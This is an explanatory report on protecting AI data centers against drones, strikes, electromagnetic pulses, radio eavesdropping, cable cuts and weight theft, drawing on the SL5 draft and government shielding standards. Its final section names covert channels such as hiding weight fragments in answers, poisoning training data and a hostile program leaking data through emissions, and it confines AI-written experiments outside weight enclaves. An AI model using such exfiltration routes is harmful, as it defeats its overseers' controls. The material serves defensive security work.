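In most countries, a private company may do little about a drone except monitor it. US federal law treats drones as aircraft, so shooting one down can be a crime, and it bans the private use of jammers. These rules protect other people. DefenseScoop's *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (2026) notes that a jammer can disrupt the radar, radio and satellite navigation of passing airliners. A drone that is shot down could also hit someone on the ground.

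The US rules are changing, mainly for public authorities. In November 2026, five federal departments agreed on a common process for testing and using counter-drone systems. The Federal Aviation Administration will review each proposed system and can restrict the airspace around it. A new interim federal rule on how to deal with unauthorized drones also affects police, airports and stadiums, according to Law360's *How New Counter-Drone Rule Will Reshape Event Security*. A data center owner would be unwise to buy a jammer before getting permission to use it.

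Some European utilities want to shoot down drones themselves, and a few governments have begun to give companies powers that used to belong to the armed forces, according to C4ISRNet's *Europe weighs giving utilities, infrastructure companies more powers to bring down drones* (2026). The technology is developing faster than the rules, and in some countries it isn't clear who has the right to order a response. The order would have to come quickly, because a drone flying at 180 kilometers an hour covers 5 kilometers in 100 seconds.

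That is too little time to phone a ministry, but enough for an alarm to clear staff from the outer walls, close the smoke dampers and start the generators. None of these steps requires permission to shoot at the drone. Some detectors raise legal questions because they intercept the radio traffic between a drone and its pilot, so the operator should get legal advice before installing one.

In the United States, local police would probably arrive first. In Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, a commentator with decades in policing and national security asks whether those departments have the staff, equipment and information for a serious incident. He recommends a joint exercise in which a threat and an unexplained outage happen at the same time, so that everyone learns who can let the police in and who knows which services are down. The exercise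 would cost little, and it could also include the fire crews and their switches.

### Air defense, and distance between sites

Only governments have weapons that can stop a large attack, and they never have enough of them. Iran fired 165 ballistic missiles, two cruise missiles and more than 540 drones at the UAE in the opening days of the war, according to Emirati figures reported by 404 Media. If the defenders had stopped 95 percent of the drones, at least 27 would still have gotten through. Nick Reiners, an analyst at Eurasia Group, told Hürriyet Daily News that Russia has too little air defense for a country its size. Data centers there also compete with air bases and oil refineries for that protection.

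In August 2026, before the strikes on Yandex, Putin signed a decree that allows the state to take temporary control of critical facilities if their owners fail to protect them, including from drones. The decree pressures owners to spend more on nets and walls but doesn't supply them with missiles.

The remaining defense is to keep the work and the data in several places, far enough apart that one enemy can't reach them all. The distance needed depends on the enemy. Amazon's 100-kilometer spacing failed against Iran. The three Yandex sites are more than 200 kilometers from each other, and Ukraine still hit them all within four days. Storing data in a country the enemy hesitates to attack may protect it better than any distance within one country. Ukraine keeps critical data on servers in allied countries, where Russia could strike only by attacking another state. Russian law requires companies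 to store data in Russia, so Yandex's customers could not move theirs anywhere safer.

This defense depends on the data links. Amazon's customers escaped because they could copy their files to another region, in some cases after the first strikes. The owner of a site that has cut its outside connections to keep thieves out would have to make copies beforehand and move them by courier or over an encrypted line. Each copy of a model's weights also gives thieves another place to steal them from, so the owner has to guard a copy abroad as carefully as the original.

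## Shielding against radio signals and electromagnetic pulses

Concrete protects a data hall from fragments, but radio waves pass through most building materials. Chips emit faint radio waves as they work, and a listener outside could use these to learn something about the model. A strong pulse from outside can also damage the chips without leaving a mark on the building. A Faraday cage, a continuous conducting enclosure that weakens electromagnetic fields passing through it, protects against both.

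### How a metal box stops radio waves

When a radio wave hits a metal wall, its electric field pushes the electrons in the metal back and forth. The moving electrons produce a field of their own, which cancels most of the wave behind the wall and sends its energy back the way it came. Whatever does enter the metal weakens as it goes deeper, because it drives currents that turn its energy into heat. Engineers describe this absorption by the skin depth, the distance over which the field falls to about 37 percent of its strength:

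skin depth = √(resistivity ÷ (π × frequency × permeability))

In copper, the skin depth is about 0.002 millimeters at 1 gigahertz (a billion cycles a second) but 0.56 millimeters at 14 kilohertz. Thin foil therefore absorbs high-frequency waves well and low-frequency ones hardly at all. Low-frequency magnetic fields are the hardest to stop because metal also reflects them poorly. Steel responds much more strongly to magnetic fields than copper does (it has a higher permeability), so its skin depth at 14 kilohertz is only about a tenth of a millimeter. CISA's *Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Protection and Resilience Guidelines for Critical Infrastructure and Equipment* (2019) favors steel for its performance at low frequencies and its strength.

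Engineers measure the reduction, or attenuation, in decibels (dB):

attenuation = 20 × log₁₀(field without the cage ÷ field with it)

Every 20 decibels of shielding divides the field by 10. The table starts from 50,000 volts per meter, a common planning figure for the peak of a nuclear electromagnetic pulse.

| Attenuation | Field divided by | What is left of 50,000 volts per meter |
|---|---|---|
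| 20 dB | 10 | 5,000 |
| 30 dB | about 32 | about 1,600 |
| 80 dB | 10,000 | 5 |
| 100 dB | 100,000 | 0.5 |

CISA also expresses these figures as percentages, which can make large differences look small. A 30-decibel wall stops about 97 percent of the field and an 80-decibel wall stops 99.99 percent, so the 80-decibel wall lets through about 300 times less.

Each skin depth of metal adds about 8.7 decibels of shielding. NAVFAC's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026), a building specification from the US Navy's construction command, uses steel sheet 3.4 millimeters thick by default. At 14 kilohertz, that is about 34 skin depths, which in theory provides nearly 300 decibels. But its default for the finished enclosure is only 20 decibels against magnetic fields at that frequency, probably because doors and seams leak far more than the sheet does.

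The length of a gap matters more than its area, because the currents in the wall have to flow around it. A slit half a wavelength long (15 centimeters at 1 gigahertz) lets waves through almost as if the wall weren't there, even if the slit is thinner than paper. By a common rule of thumb, a 1.5-centimeter slit limits the wall to about 20 decibels of shielding at 1 gigahertz, and a 1.5-millimeter slit limits it to about 40. A wall that has to provide 100 decibels for decades therefore usually needs continuous welds.

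### Keeping information in

TEMPEST is the US government's name for measures that stop equipment from leaking information through its emissions. Encryption alone can't prevent these leaks. Even when a chip's inputs and outputs are encrypted, it has to decrypt the data to compute with it, and its emissions vary with the computation.

Academic researchers have recovered details of AI models from such emissions. They typically record the emissions with a small antenna while a chip runs a model, then match patterns in the signal to particular calculations. They have identified the number and types of a model's layers and, on some small chips, recovered weights. Most of these experiments used simple or low-power chips, an antenna very close to the chip, and many repeated runs.

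A data center accelerator performs many calculations at once, and it sits among thousands of similar chips whose electromagnetic emissions overlap. An attacker using published methods therefore seems very unlikely to be able to copy a leading model's weights from outside the building. Learning something about the model's structure is more plausible, and intelligence agencies may have better methods that aren't public. A hostile program on an isolated machine might also send data out by deliberately varying the machine's emissions, which would be easier to pick up than unintended ones.

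How much shielding a site needs depends on how close a listener can get. In open air, the field strength of a radio wave is inversely proportional to distance. If a listener could pick up a signal from 100 meters away with no shielding, a 30-decibel wall would cut that to about 3 meters, and an 80-decibel wall to 1 centimeter. A guarded fence a long way from the building therefore reduces the shielding needed.

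The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues specifies two layers of shielding. The outer layer is the room, which must follow Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the US rules for rooms where agencies handle their most sensitive secrets. The draft bans wireless devices in the room and allows windows only if they are shielded and safety codes require them. It also requires equipment that smooths the power supply, because the current a chip draws changes with its work and someone could read the pattern from the power line. The inner layer is a shielded enclosure, built to the US National Security Agency's specification NSA 94-106, around each rack that holds the weights of the most advanced models.

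NSA 94-106 calls for up to 100 decibels of shielding at 10 gigahertz, according to In Compliance Magazine. Typical ICD 705 construction, with metal foil between layers of drywall, falls far short of that. The government's guide to ICD 705 rooms is the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). A certified TEMPEST specialist decides how much shielding each room needs. Since July 2023, the US Navy has required radio shielding in all its new rooms of this kind, according to the contractor Adamo Security.

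An AI company may find it hard to copy this system. Thiergart and colleagues would let the company's own security chief or site security manager approve its facilities, so it is unclear who would do the TEMPEST specialist's job.

### Keeping pulses out

CISA distinguishes pulses from high-altitude nuclear explosions, pulses from nuclear explosions near the ground, and interference from local transmitters. A data center close enough to a near-ground explosion to be affected by its pulse may suffer more damage from the explosion itself, so the other two threats matter more for planning.

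A nuclear weapon that explodes 15 miles or more above the Earth can affect a huge area. Its pulse has three parts:

| Part | Duration | What it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | Less than a microsecond | Electronics, above all those attached to cables |
| E2 | Up to about 10 milliseconds | Much the same equipment as lightning |
| E3 | Up to several minutes | Power grids and undersea cables |

E1 does the most direct harm to computers. According to CISA (2022), E1 induces abnormally high voltages in cables and antennas. Small devices without long cables are relatively immune, but cables run throughout a data center. Protection against E1 usually works against E2 as well.

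CISA puts the peak E3 field at 85 volts per kilometer for the southern part of the continental United States, about 600,000 times weaker than 50,000 volts per meter. But E3 acts along the whole length of a transmission line, so a 100-kilometer line could pick up 8,500 volts. The resulting current can overheat large transformers, and a cage around the data hall does not protect a transformer at a distant substation.

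Solar storms have a similar effect on the grid. In 1989, one shut down Quebec's grid in under two minutes and left more than six million people without power for nine hours.

A local transmitter affects a much smaller area than a nuclear pulse, but an extremist group or a criminal could more plausibly get one than a nuclear missile. Keeping vehicles away from the building also helps, since doubling the distance roughly halves the field. ATIS's *EMP/HEMP Resilience* (2026), a slide presentation from a US telecoms standards organization, ranks solar storms as the most likely of these threats and nuclear pulses as the least likely but most damaging. That order seems sensible, but it is a judgment that nobody has the data to test.

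The strictest rules are military. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-188-125-1* (1998) covers communication and command centers that have to keep working through a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. The current edition, *MIL-STD-188-125-1 Revision A* (2021), sets minimum performance and leaves the design to the builder.

| Requirement | Main purpose | Attenuation | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
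| NSA 94-106, according to In Compliance Magazine | Keeping information in | Up to 100 dB | 10 gigahertz |
| CISA, Level 3 | Keeping pulses out where outages may last only minutes | At least 30 dB | Up to 10 gigahertz |
| CISA, Level 4 | The same where outages may last only seconds | At least 80 dB | Up to 10 gigahertz |
| Department of Defense, 1998, for pipes and vents | Keeping a nuclear pulse out | At least 80 dB | 1 gigahertz |
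| NAVFAC, default for electric fields and radio waves | Keeping a nuclear pulse out | At least 100 dB | 14 kilohertz to 1 gigahertz |
| NAVFAC, default for magnetic fields | The same | 20 dB, rising to 100 dB | 14 kilohertz to 1 megahertz |

The military figures stop at 1 gigahertz because E1 lies mostly below a few hundred megahertz. Local transmitters and eavesdroppers' receivers can work at higher frequencies, so a cage that passed the military test might be much less effective against them. An operator who wants one cage to block both electromagnetic pulses and radio signals should have it designed and tested up to 10 gigahertz.

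Most commercial sites don't need this much. Defense One (2022) quotes government advice that owners who can tolerate an outage may rely on restarting their systems or repairing them with spare parts. That works for a training run, which can resume from a checkpoint, as long as the pulse hasn't destroyed more chips than the operator can replace.

CISA recommends its Level 2 protection for organizations that can tolerate hours of interruption. Level 2 consists mainly of surge protectors, fiber instead of copper cables, and an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) that always feeds the equipment through its battery circuit. Some cheaper UPS units take up to 25 milliseconds to switch to battery power and let voltage spikes through in the meantime.

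CISA also warns against connecting backup generators to the grid through an automatic switch without very good surge protection, because the power line could carry a pulse into the generator's electronics. Data centers depend on these switches to start their generators within minutes. Surge protectors at the switch are probably the best purchase a commercial operator can make against pulses, and they also help against lightning.

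### Getting power, coolant and data through the wall

A data center inside a metal shield still needs cables, pipes and vents, and each one that passes through the shield is a possible leak. Metal wires are the worst, because they can pick up a pulse outside and carry it in. The Department of Defense would ideally bring all the pipes and cables through the wall in one place, with no more than two feeds from the grid.

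Each power cable passes through a surge arrester, which diverts sudden high voltages, and then through a filter. The filter lets through ordinary current, which alternates at 50 or 60 cycles a second, and blocks much faster changes. In the military test, engineers inject a pulse of 2,500 amperes into the outside terminal, and no more than 10 amperes may get through to the inside.

Power-line filters for an AI data center take up a lot of space. At 480 volts, a 10-megawatt hall draws about 12,000 amperes, while the largest filter in NAVFAC's table of ratings handles 1,200. The hall would need at least 10 sets of filters, with a separate filter for every wire. NAVFAC advises loading filters to only half their rating where equipment distorts the current, as computers often do, so the number could double.

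A metal pipe can also carry current along its outside. Builders therefore weld it to the wall all the way around, so that the current flows into the wall instead of continuing indoors. The hollow inside of the pipe is a separate problem, but a simple one, because a radio wave can't travel along a metal tube that is too narrow for it. Engineers call such a tube a waveguide below cutoff. For a round, empty tube, the cutoff frequency is:

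cutoff = 1.84 × speed of light ÷ (π × diameter)

A tube 1 centimeter in diameter has a cutoff frequency of about 17.6 gigahertz. Waves below this frequency enter the tube but die out quickly. Well below the cutoff, they lose about 32 decibels for each diameter of tube length, so a tube 2.5 centimeters long weakens them by about 80 decibels. The loss is smaller nearer the cutoff. At 10 gigahertz it is about 26 decibels per diameter, so a loss of 100 decibels requires a tube nearly 4 centimeters long.

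Filling the same tube with water coolant lowers its cutoff to about 2 gigahertz, because radio waves travel about nine times more slowly in water than in air. Water strongly absorbs higher-frequency waves, which makes up for part of the lost shielding, but engineers should calculate and test the pipe's shielding with the coolant in it.

The Department of Defense requires a cutoff of at least 1.5 gigahertz. An empty pipe can be almost 12 centimeters wide and still meet that requirement, but a pipe full of water has to be narrower than about 1.3 centimeters. Many short, narrow tubes side by side can carry the flow instead. A 100-kilowatt rack needs 2.4 liters of water a second, which takes about 15 one-centimeter tubes in each direction if the water moves at 2 meters a second. The water has to be clean, because narrow tubes clog more easily than wide ones.

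Air vents work the same way, using a metal honeycomb in which each cell is a narrow tube. Liquid cooling makes a cage easier to build because air cooling would need a much larger honeycomb.

Data lines are the easiest to bring through the shield. Glass fiber doesn't conduct electricity, so it can pass through a narrow tube without a filter, provided the cable contains no metal. NAVFAC recommends converting voice and data lines to fiber before they reach the shielded wall. It advises the same for fire alarms because a filter can make some alarm circuits report a fault.

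### Chip, rack, room or hall

A cage can surround anything from a single chip to a whole building. The table compares cages for a rack, a room of 6 by 6 meters, and a hall of 24 by 15 meters that holds 100 racks.

| What the cage encloses | Cost | Doors | Maintenance | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Low per chip, but the manufacturer has to design it in | None | None, except replacing the part | Samples in a laboratory |
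| Rack | About 11 square meters of metal, plus filters and tubes for every rack | At least one per rack, which staff open for every repair | Many small seals | Mostly in the factory |
| Room | About 140 square meters of steel | One main entrance, often with two doors in a row | A few doors and filters | About 9,000 readings |
| Hall | About 1,200 square meters of steel, weighing 32 tons | Several, including one for heavy equipment | Every new cable or pipe can create a leak | About 70,000 readings |

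Shielding a chip with a metal cover is useful mainly as an extra layer of protection, because the chip's power and data wires can still carry signals past the cover.

Shielding 100 racks separately takes about as much metal as shielding the whole hall, so the difference in cost comes mainly from the openings. Separate racks need 100 sets of filters, tubes and doors, as well as fiber for every connection to another rack. Some AI systems link neighboring racks with copper, and those racks would have to share an enclosure. But an operator can add shielded racks to an existing building and shield only the ones that need it. WaterISAC's *EMP Shielding Best Practices for Critical Infrastructure* describes similar advice from the Department of Homeland Security, which recommends grouping the most urgent equipment and building the barrier around it. At a site that uses nearly all its chips to run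 one valuable model, almost every rack holds weights and would need shielding.

The testing figures follow the Department of Defense's method. Engineers put a transmitter on one side of the wall and a receiver on the other, and compare the signal with one measured in the open. They repeat this for every section of wall and roof up to about 3 meters square, at 380 frequencies and with the antennas turned two ways. The hall has 92 such sections, without counting the floor:

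92 × 380 × 2 ≈ 70,000 readings

Doors, pipes and vents need further tests. A cage can pass with up to 10 percent of the readings in a frequency band falling short, as long as no three in a row do. This allowance is reasonable for blocking a pulse, whose energy is spread over many frequencies, but less reassuring for protecting secrets, because an eavesdropper can tune to whichever frequency leaks.

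Doors are the first part of a shield to wear out. A typical shielded door has a metal edge that slides between two rows of springy metal fingers, and a bent finger or a layer of dirt opens a gap. NAVFAC requires manufacturers to test each design through 100,000 openings, which a door opened 100 times a day would reach in under three years. High-security entrances have two doors and a lock that always keeps at least one shut, so moving a replacement rack into the hall takes planning.

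Staff may not notice when a shielding cage has deteriorated, because the computers inside work just as well without it. The operator therefore has to schedule inspections and retest the affected area after every change to the wall.

CISA estimates that Level 3 protection costs far less than 1 percent of the price of the system at many sites, and Level 4 between 1 and 5 percent if the owner plans it from the start. For a billion-dollar system, Level 4 would cost $10 million to $50 million. These figures may be too low for AI because they date from 2019, before racks drew 100 kilowatts and needed so much coolant, and because one of the two principal authors runs a company that specializes in pulse protection.

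Shielding a whole room or hall is probably the better choice for a new building meant to hold the most sensitive models, because it needs fewer openings per chip and staff can repair the racks without breaking the seal. Shielded racks suit an older building or a site with only a few sensitive machines. The 300-megawatt commercial site from the earlier example would benefit more from surge protectors and spare parts than from either kind of shielding.

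### What a cage leaves open

A few millimeters of steel won't stop an explosion, and a blast too weak to break through the steel could still bend it enough to open a seam. Cooling towers and condensers have to stand outside the steel cage, so they and their electronics need separate protection against pulses.

Power and fuel supplies can also fail. The Department of Defense requires protected sites to generate enough power for their work without the grid, and CISA recommends 30 days of fuel or another protected power source for Level 3. At full load, the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example would need about 19 million liters of diesel to run for 30 days, 15 times as much as its tanks hold.

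Power filters also let slow changes in electricity use through. A site's use rises when a large training run starts and falls when it stops, so anyone who can read the utility's meter can tell when the chips are busy, though they can probably learn very little about the model.

The fiber is the most important opening in the cage, because the shielding has no effect on the light inside it. An intruder with a stolen administrator password can send commands over the fiber into a room with 100 decibels of shielding, and a copy of the weights can leave the same way. Thiergart and colleagues therefore combine shielding with their cap on outbound data.

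## Keeping the data links open

Batteries and diesel generators can power a data center for a while if the grid fails, but nothing on site can replace its data links. If someone cuts every link to a data center that serves outside users, that service stops immediately.

### From the data hall to the user

Fiber leaves a data hall through ducts, buried pipes that run to the site's edge. Beyond the site, it joins regional cables, which often follow roads and railways. These lead to exchange points, buildings where separate networks connect. Some business customers avoid the public internet by using an on-ramp, a dedicated connection to a cloud company's network. According to Christian, on-ramps are in colocation facilities, buildings where many companies rent space, so these customers depend on one more building.

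Subsea cables carry more than 99 percent of international data, according to *Asia can't afford a 'cloudless' day* by Jain (2026), who works for the network company Tata Communications. Business Standard's *An oceanic task* puts their share of traffic between continents at 95 to 99 percent. The cables come ashore at landing stations, which tend to be close together. A retired admiral told Business Standard that about 13 of India's 18 cables land along the same six kilometers of coast.

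The data center's operator usually controls only the ducts. It has to buy the rest of the route from other companies, which may not volunteer where their cables run.

### When the cables work but the service doesn't

Routing, name lookup and login also have to work. In routing, neighboring networks share which addresses they can reach and use this information to choose a path for traffic. Name lookup, or DNS, turns a service's name into a numeric address. Login checks the identity of whoever is requesting access.

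A second cable would not have helped in two AI service outages in 2026. ChatGPT failed for many users on September 3 and took several hours to recover fully. International Business Times' *Is ChatGPT Down?* reports that OpenAI attributed the outage to a routing error. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* reports that a login fault disrupted Anthropic's Claude chatbot and coding tool for about two hours on November 13.

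A much larger failure began at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The automatic system that manages DNS for the DynamoDB database service had a race condition, a fault that appears only when processes run in certain orders. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* explains that the DNS record for the database's address in northern Virginia was empty, so other programs couldn't find the database.

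AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) reports that the database errors lasted until 2:40 a.m., but the disruption continued until 2:20 p.m. It continued because other services relied on the database, including the one that starts new virtual servers (InfoQ, 2025). A fault of less than three hours therefore caused more than 14 hours of disruption, with no damage to any cable. One sensible precaution is to make the DNS software reject an empty record and keep the last one that worked.

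### What a cut stops

When a data center loses its connection, inference for outside users stops at once, although the chips are undamaged and can resume when the connection returns. Storing copies of data closer to users doesn't help much. A streaming company can keep a popular film on servers near its viewers, but every new AI query creates new data, as Bhatt points out in *Subsea cables*.

Training at a single site can continue without outside data links if the training data is already stored there. At roughly 4 bytes per token, 30 trillion tokens of text take up 120 terabytes, which fits in one rack of drives. Images and video need far more space.

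The run may still stop if the servers have to contact an outside system for name lookup, login or a software license. Even a cloud company's own staff depend on such systems. AWS (2021) describes an internal network that hosts its monitoring, internal DNS and authorization services. An operator who wants training to survive a cut should keep working copies of these services on site and have staff there who can use them. Checkpoints will also have to stay on site until the link returns, so a fire during the outage could destroy both the run and its latest backup.

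Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by practicing tasks and getting scores, is often easier to divide between sites. One site can update the weights while another runs the model to produce practice answers. The second site needs a new copy of the weights after each update. In a test in *TensorHub* (2026), each GPU at the second site waited 7.8 seconds for its copy in a 68-second training step. Sending one copy across the link and distributing it locally shortened the step to 60 seconds. If the link failed, the second site could keep using its old weights for a while, but its answers would become steadily less useful.

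Ordinary training spread over several sites stalls if one site drops out, because all the sites have to combine their results after every batch.

### Links between sites that train together

Training across sites is becoming more common as models outgrow individual data centers, according to *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026). *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has connected sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart. Microsoft's network for AI uses 120,000 miles of new and repurposed dedicated fiber, according to the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*.

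The capacity of these links varies enormously. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) gives 16 to 48 petabits a second between a pair of regions, where a petabit is a million gigabits. The test network in *GeoPipe* (2025) has much less capacity. At the other extreme, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has trained a model using bandwidth that existing internet connections between data centers could provide. The table also includes a hypothetical network from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

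| Network | Capacity | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 16 to 48 petabits a second per pair of regions | Several regions |
| Epoch AI, hypothetical | 6 petabits a second between neighboring sites | 23 sites on 4,800 kilometers of fiber |
| *GeoPipe*, test network | 3.2 terabits a second in total | 120 kilometers |
| Google, training test | 2 to 5 gigabits a second | Four US regions |

Epoch AI's example shows why conventional training needs so much capacity. The sites process a batch in about 4.8 seconds and then have to exchange changes to 72 trillion weights. At 16 bits per weight:

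- **Sending the changes:** 72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits a second ≈ 0.19 seconds
- **Travel time in the fiber:** 4,800 kilometers × 5 microseconds ≈ 0.02 seconds

The exchange adds a little under 5 percent to each training step. On these figures, losing half the link capacity would lengthen a step by only about 4 percent. Losing 99 percent would make each step almost five times as long, and losing all of it would stop the run. A low-capacity backup link would therefore be less useful for training than for inference, where it could at least carry the most urgent answers.

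Epoch AI also notes that every link adds a point of failure. If each of the 23 links in its ring is down 0.1 percent of the time, and the failures are independent, at least one will be down for a total of about eight days a year. Software that could send data the other way around the ring would keep the run going after one break, though more slowly. Two simultaneous breaks would split the ring, but this would happen for only about two hours a year. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers, so paying for extra routes looks reasonable.

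Google's method, Decoupled DiLoCo, reduces dependence on data links by letting each site train its own copy of the model. Each site sends its changes in small pieces to a synchronizer, a program that combines the pieces it has received without waiting for every site. A site that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from another site when it comes back online.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds. With the chips in eight separate groups, 88 percent of the computing time went to useful work, compared with 58 percent for conventional training that could drop failed machines. A model with 5 billion weights performed about equally well on tests when trained by either method.

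The real training run across four regions produced a model with 12 billion weights, which is small by current standards. The published experiments also simulated broken chips but not a week-long cut to a link. During a long cut, an isolated site's copy of the model could drift so far from the others that much of the site's work would be wasted. Operators should also protect the synchronizer and spread it over several sites so that one cut can't isolate all of it.

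### Two routes through one trench

The arithmetic for paired power feeds also applies to fiber. If two routes are each down 0.1 percent of the time and fail independently, they are both down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If 10 percent of failures hit both routes, for example because they share a trench, that rises to about 53 minutes a year.

A third independent route would reduce the 32 seconds to a small fraction of a second. A third route through the shared trench would cost just as much but leave the 53 minutes almost unchanged.

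Repair time also matters. A subsea cable that breaks once every five years and takes 30 days to repair is down 1.6 percent of the time. Two such cables with independent faults would both be down for about 2.4 hours a year on average. If repairs took 15 days, that would fall to about 35 minutes, because halving each cable's downtime cuts the overlap to a quarter. Access to a repair ship can therefore be as useful as another cable.

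Routes can also meet inside the building. Meta describes two ways to connect the switches at either end of its long links. Pairing them one to one is simpler to manage but concentrates the risk, while spreading the links over several switches gives more alternative paths.

### Recent cuts and their causes

Most damage to subsea cables comes from accidents such as dragged anchors, fishing and earthquakes. Business Standard adds that deliberate damage can be hard to tell from accidental damage.

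Late on September 5, 2025, Universal Time, cable cuts in the Red Sea disrupted some of the outside connections of several networks in the Gulf and India. Public reports identified two damaged cables, and the monitoring company Kentik had private information about two more. Kentik's *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again* (2025) found that delays between cloud regions run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft increased, in some cases for days. Traffic kept flowing because other major cables on the same route were intact.

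Microsoft said its rerouting had resolved the delays by September 7, according to The Maritime Executive's *Subsea Cable Cuts in Red Sea Increase Data Delays* (2025). LexBlog's *Red Sea Cable Cuts* (2025) put the physical repairs at weeks or months. A chatbot user would hardly notice such network delays, but they might affect a training run that synchronizes every few seconds.

A ship's anchor was the leading theory when Kentik published its analysis, but nobody had confirmed the cause. Fortune's *Red Sea cable cuts disrupt internet in Asia, Middle East* (2025) noted that suspicion also fell on Yemen's Houthi movement, which had denied attacking cables in the past. An accident seems more likely, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

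According to Bhatt, a commercial ship sailing from Russia was involved in damage to a Baltic cable between Estonia and Finland in 2025. The ship's route is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove intent. *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?* (Nikolich and Gallo, 2026) reports that Britain, Norway and the United States disrupted a covert exercise involving Russian deep-sea forces off Norway in spring 2026. Bhatt says a Russian submarine was training to damage cables. That would show preparation for sabotage, but it doesn't connect Russia to any particular cut.

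Some warnings are less convincing. Bhatt cites a Chinese cable-cutting tool as a sign of growing risk, but Kentik says the tool is much the same as equipment repair crews have used for decades.

Customers depend more on spare capacity than on finding out who damaged a cable. Damage to a cable between Syria and Egypt severely disrupted the internet across Syria, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*. Syria's state telecom operator, which uses the cable, alleged sabotage, but no proof has been published. By contrast, Congo Telecom reported no loss of service after a fault on the West Africa Cable System on October 29, 2026, because its traffic switched to backup links. The repair ship wasn't due at the fault until November 11, according to Nigerian Tribune's *WACS Submarine Cable repairs enter critical phase*.

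The evidence of deliberate cuts is better on land. The attackers at the Metcalf substation cut fiber before they fired at the transformers, and the FBI investigated a series of cuts in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2014 and 2015. Crews can often splice a land cable within hours because they can drive to it, but vandals can also reach it by road.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
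|---|---|---|
| Separate routes | A cut in one trench or the loss of one exchange point | Routing, DNS and login faults |
| Several carriers | A fault in one carrier's network | Cables or trenches that the carriers share |
| Satellite | The loss of every cable | Work that needs high capacity |
| Stored data | A cut during training at one site | New questions from outside users |
| Local operation | The loss of outside links, for users and staff nearby | Users elsewhere |

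The operator's first priority should be separate cable routes, ideally running from opposite sides of the site to different exchange points. Buying from two carriers does not ensure this, since both may rent fiber in the same cable. The operator should ask for maps of the routes and a contract that bars either carrier from moving traffic onto the other's route without notice.

Satellites can keep essential work going when cables are cut. Part of Yemen's network switched to satellite service during the Red Sea cable cuts. If a question and its answer together take 10 kilobytes, a 100-megabit link can carry about 1,250 exchanges a second. That might be enough for a group of hospitals, but not for a popular chatbot. Copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights over the same link would take about 44 hours.

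Local operation means running the model close to the people who need it, perhaps inside a hospital or a government building. It's the only remedy here that lets people keep using the model when no outside link works, but it gives the owner another copy of the weights to guard. Smaller models are easier to run this way, and losing their weights would do less harm.

Customers can also keep a backup service for emergencies with a second cloud company in another region. Christian suggests this as a response to the Gulf strikes, and it could also have helped during the AWS outage if the backup didn't rely on AWS for DNS or login. A site with strict security limits on its links may be unable to use some of these alternatives.

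For the 300-megawatt commercial site, two separate routes and a small satellite link would be a sensible minimum. The operator should also host the DNS and login services for its customers somewhere that doesn't depend on the site. Otherwise, a cut that disables the site could also prevent customers from reaching the spare capacity at the operator's second site.

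## Limiting what the data links can carry

Every extra fiber route or satellite link that helps keep a data center reachable also gives attackers another way to break in and steal model weights. An operator who fears theft more than outages will want as few links as possible. But even a data center with no internet connection has to exchange data with the outside world to be useful.

### Why a wall can't isolate a data center

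The argument has four steps:

1. A useful data center has to take in data, code and replacement parts, and it has to give out answers or other results.
2. Each of these passes through the wall somewhere, whether along a fiber, on a drive or in a box of spare parts.
3. Walls, guards and metal cages can't tell a harmless file from a harmful one, because both look the same from outside.
4. An attacker who can make something harmful look like something the site needs can therefore get it in, and one who can make stolen data look like an ordinary answer can get it out.

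Physical protection alone therefore can't isolate a working AI data center. Walls still matter, because without them a thief could carry out the drives. A site may not need a permanent connection. How dangerous each opening is depends on how well the operator can check what passes through it and how much the attacker has to move.

| What crosses the wall | How an attacker could use it | Would a limit on volume help? |
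|---|---|---|
| Training data, coming in | Planting examples that corrupt the model | No, because a small number may be enough |
| Software updates, coming in | Hiding malicious code | No, because the code can be tiny |
| Spare parts, coming in | Tampering with a chip before delivery | No |
| Answers, going out | Hiding pieces of the weights among them | Yes, because the weights are very large |
| Research results, going out | Copying a secret training method | Hardly, because a method can be very short |
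| Discarded drives, going out | Keeping a complete copy of the weights | No, because one drive can hold them all |

Some of the devices that control these flows are physical too. A data diode lets data pass in only one direction, and a hardware limit caps how much can leave each second. These devices don't determine which data may pass, so someone still has to decide that.

### The SL5 draft's sealed network

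Thiergart and colleagues would put an air gap around a company's internal research network, which doesn't have to serve the public. This "SL5 network" can still span several data centers and offices, including ones in cities such as San Francisco, if every location meets the same security rules.

Within the network, machines that work directly with the weights sit in separate areas called weight enclaves. A researcher's question to the model travels from one of the offices over an encrypted line to an enclave in the data center, where the model answers it. The answer leaves through hardware that caps how many bits can exit each second.

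If the researcher wants to change the software that runs the model, she can't edit it inside the enclave. The enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a cryptographic signature, which shows who approved the code and that nobody has altered it since. Experiments that AI models write and run themselves take place on confined machines outside the enclave.

The cap is there in case everything else fails. Because it's built into hardware, it should hold even if attackers have taken over the enclave's software without anyone noticing.

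Traffic between sites passes through two encryptors in series, made by different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the traffic. Traffic from an enclave also needs hardened, alarmed conduit wherever it leaves the shielded area, even though it is encrypted.

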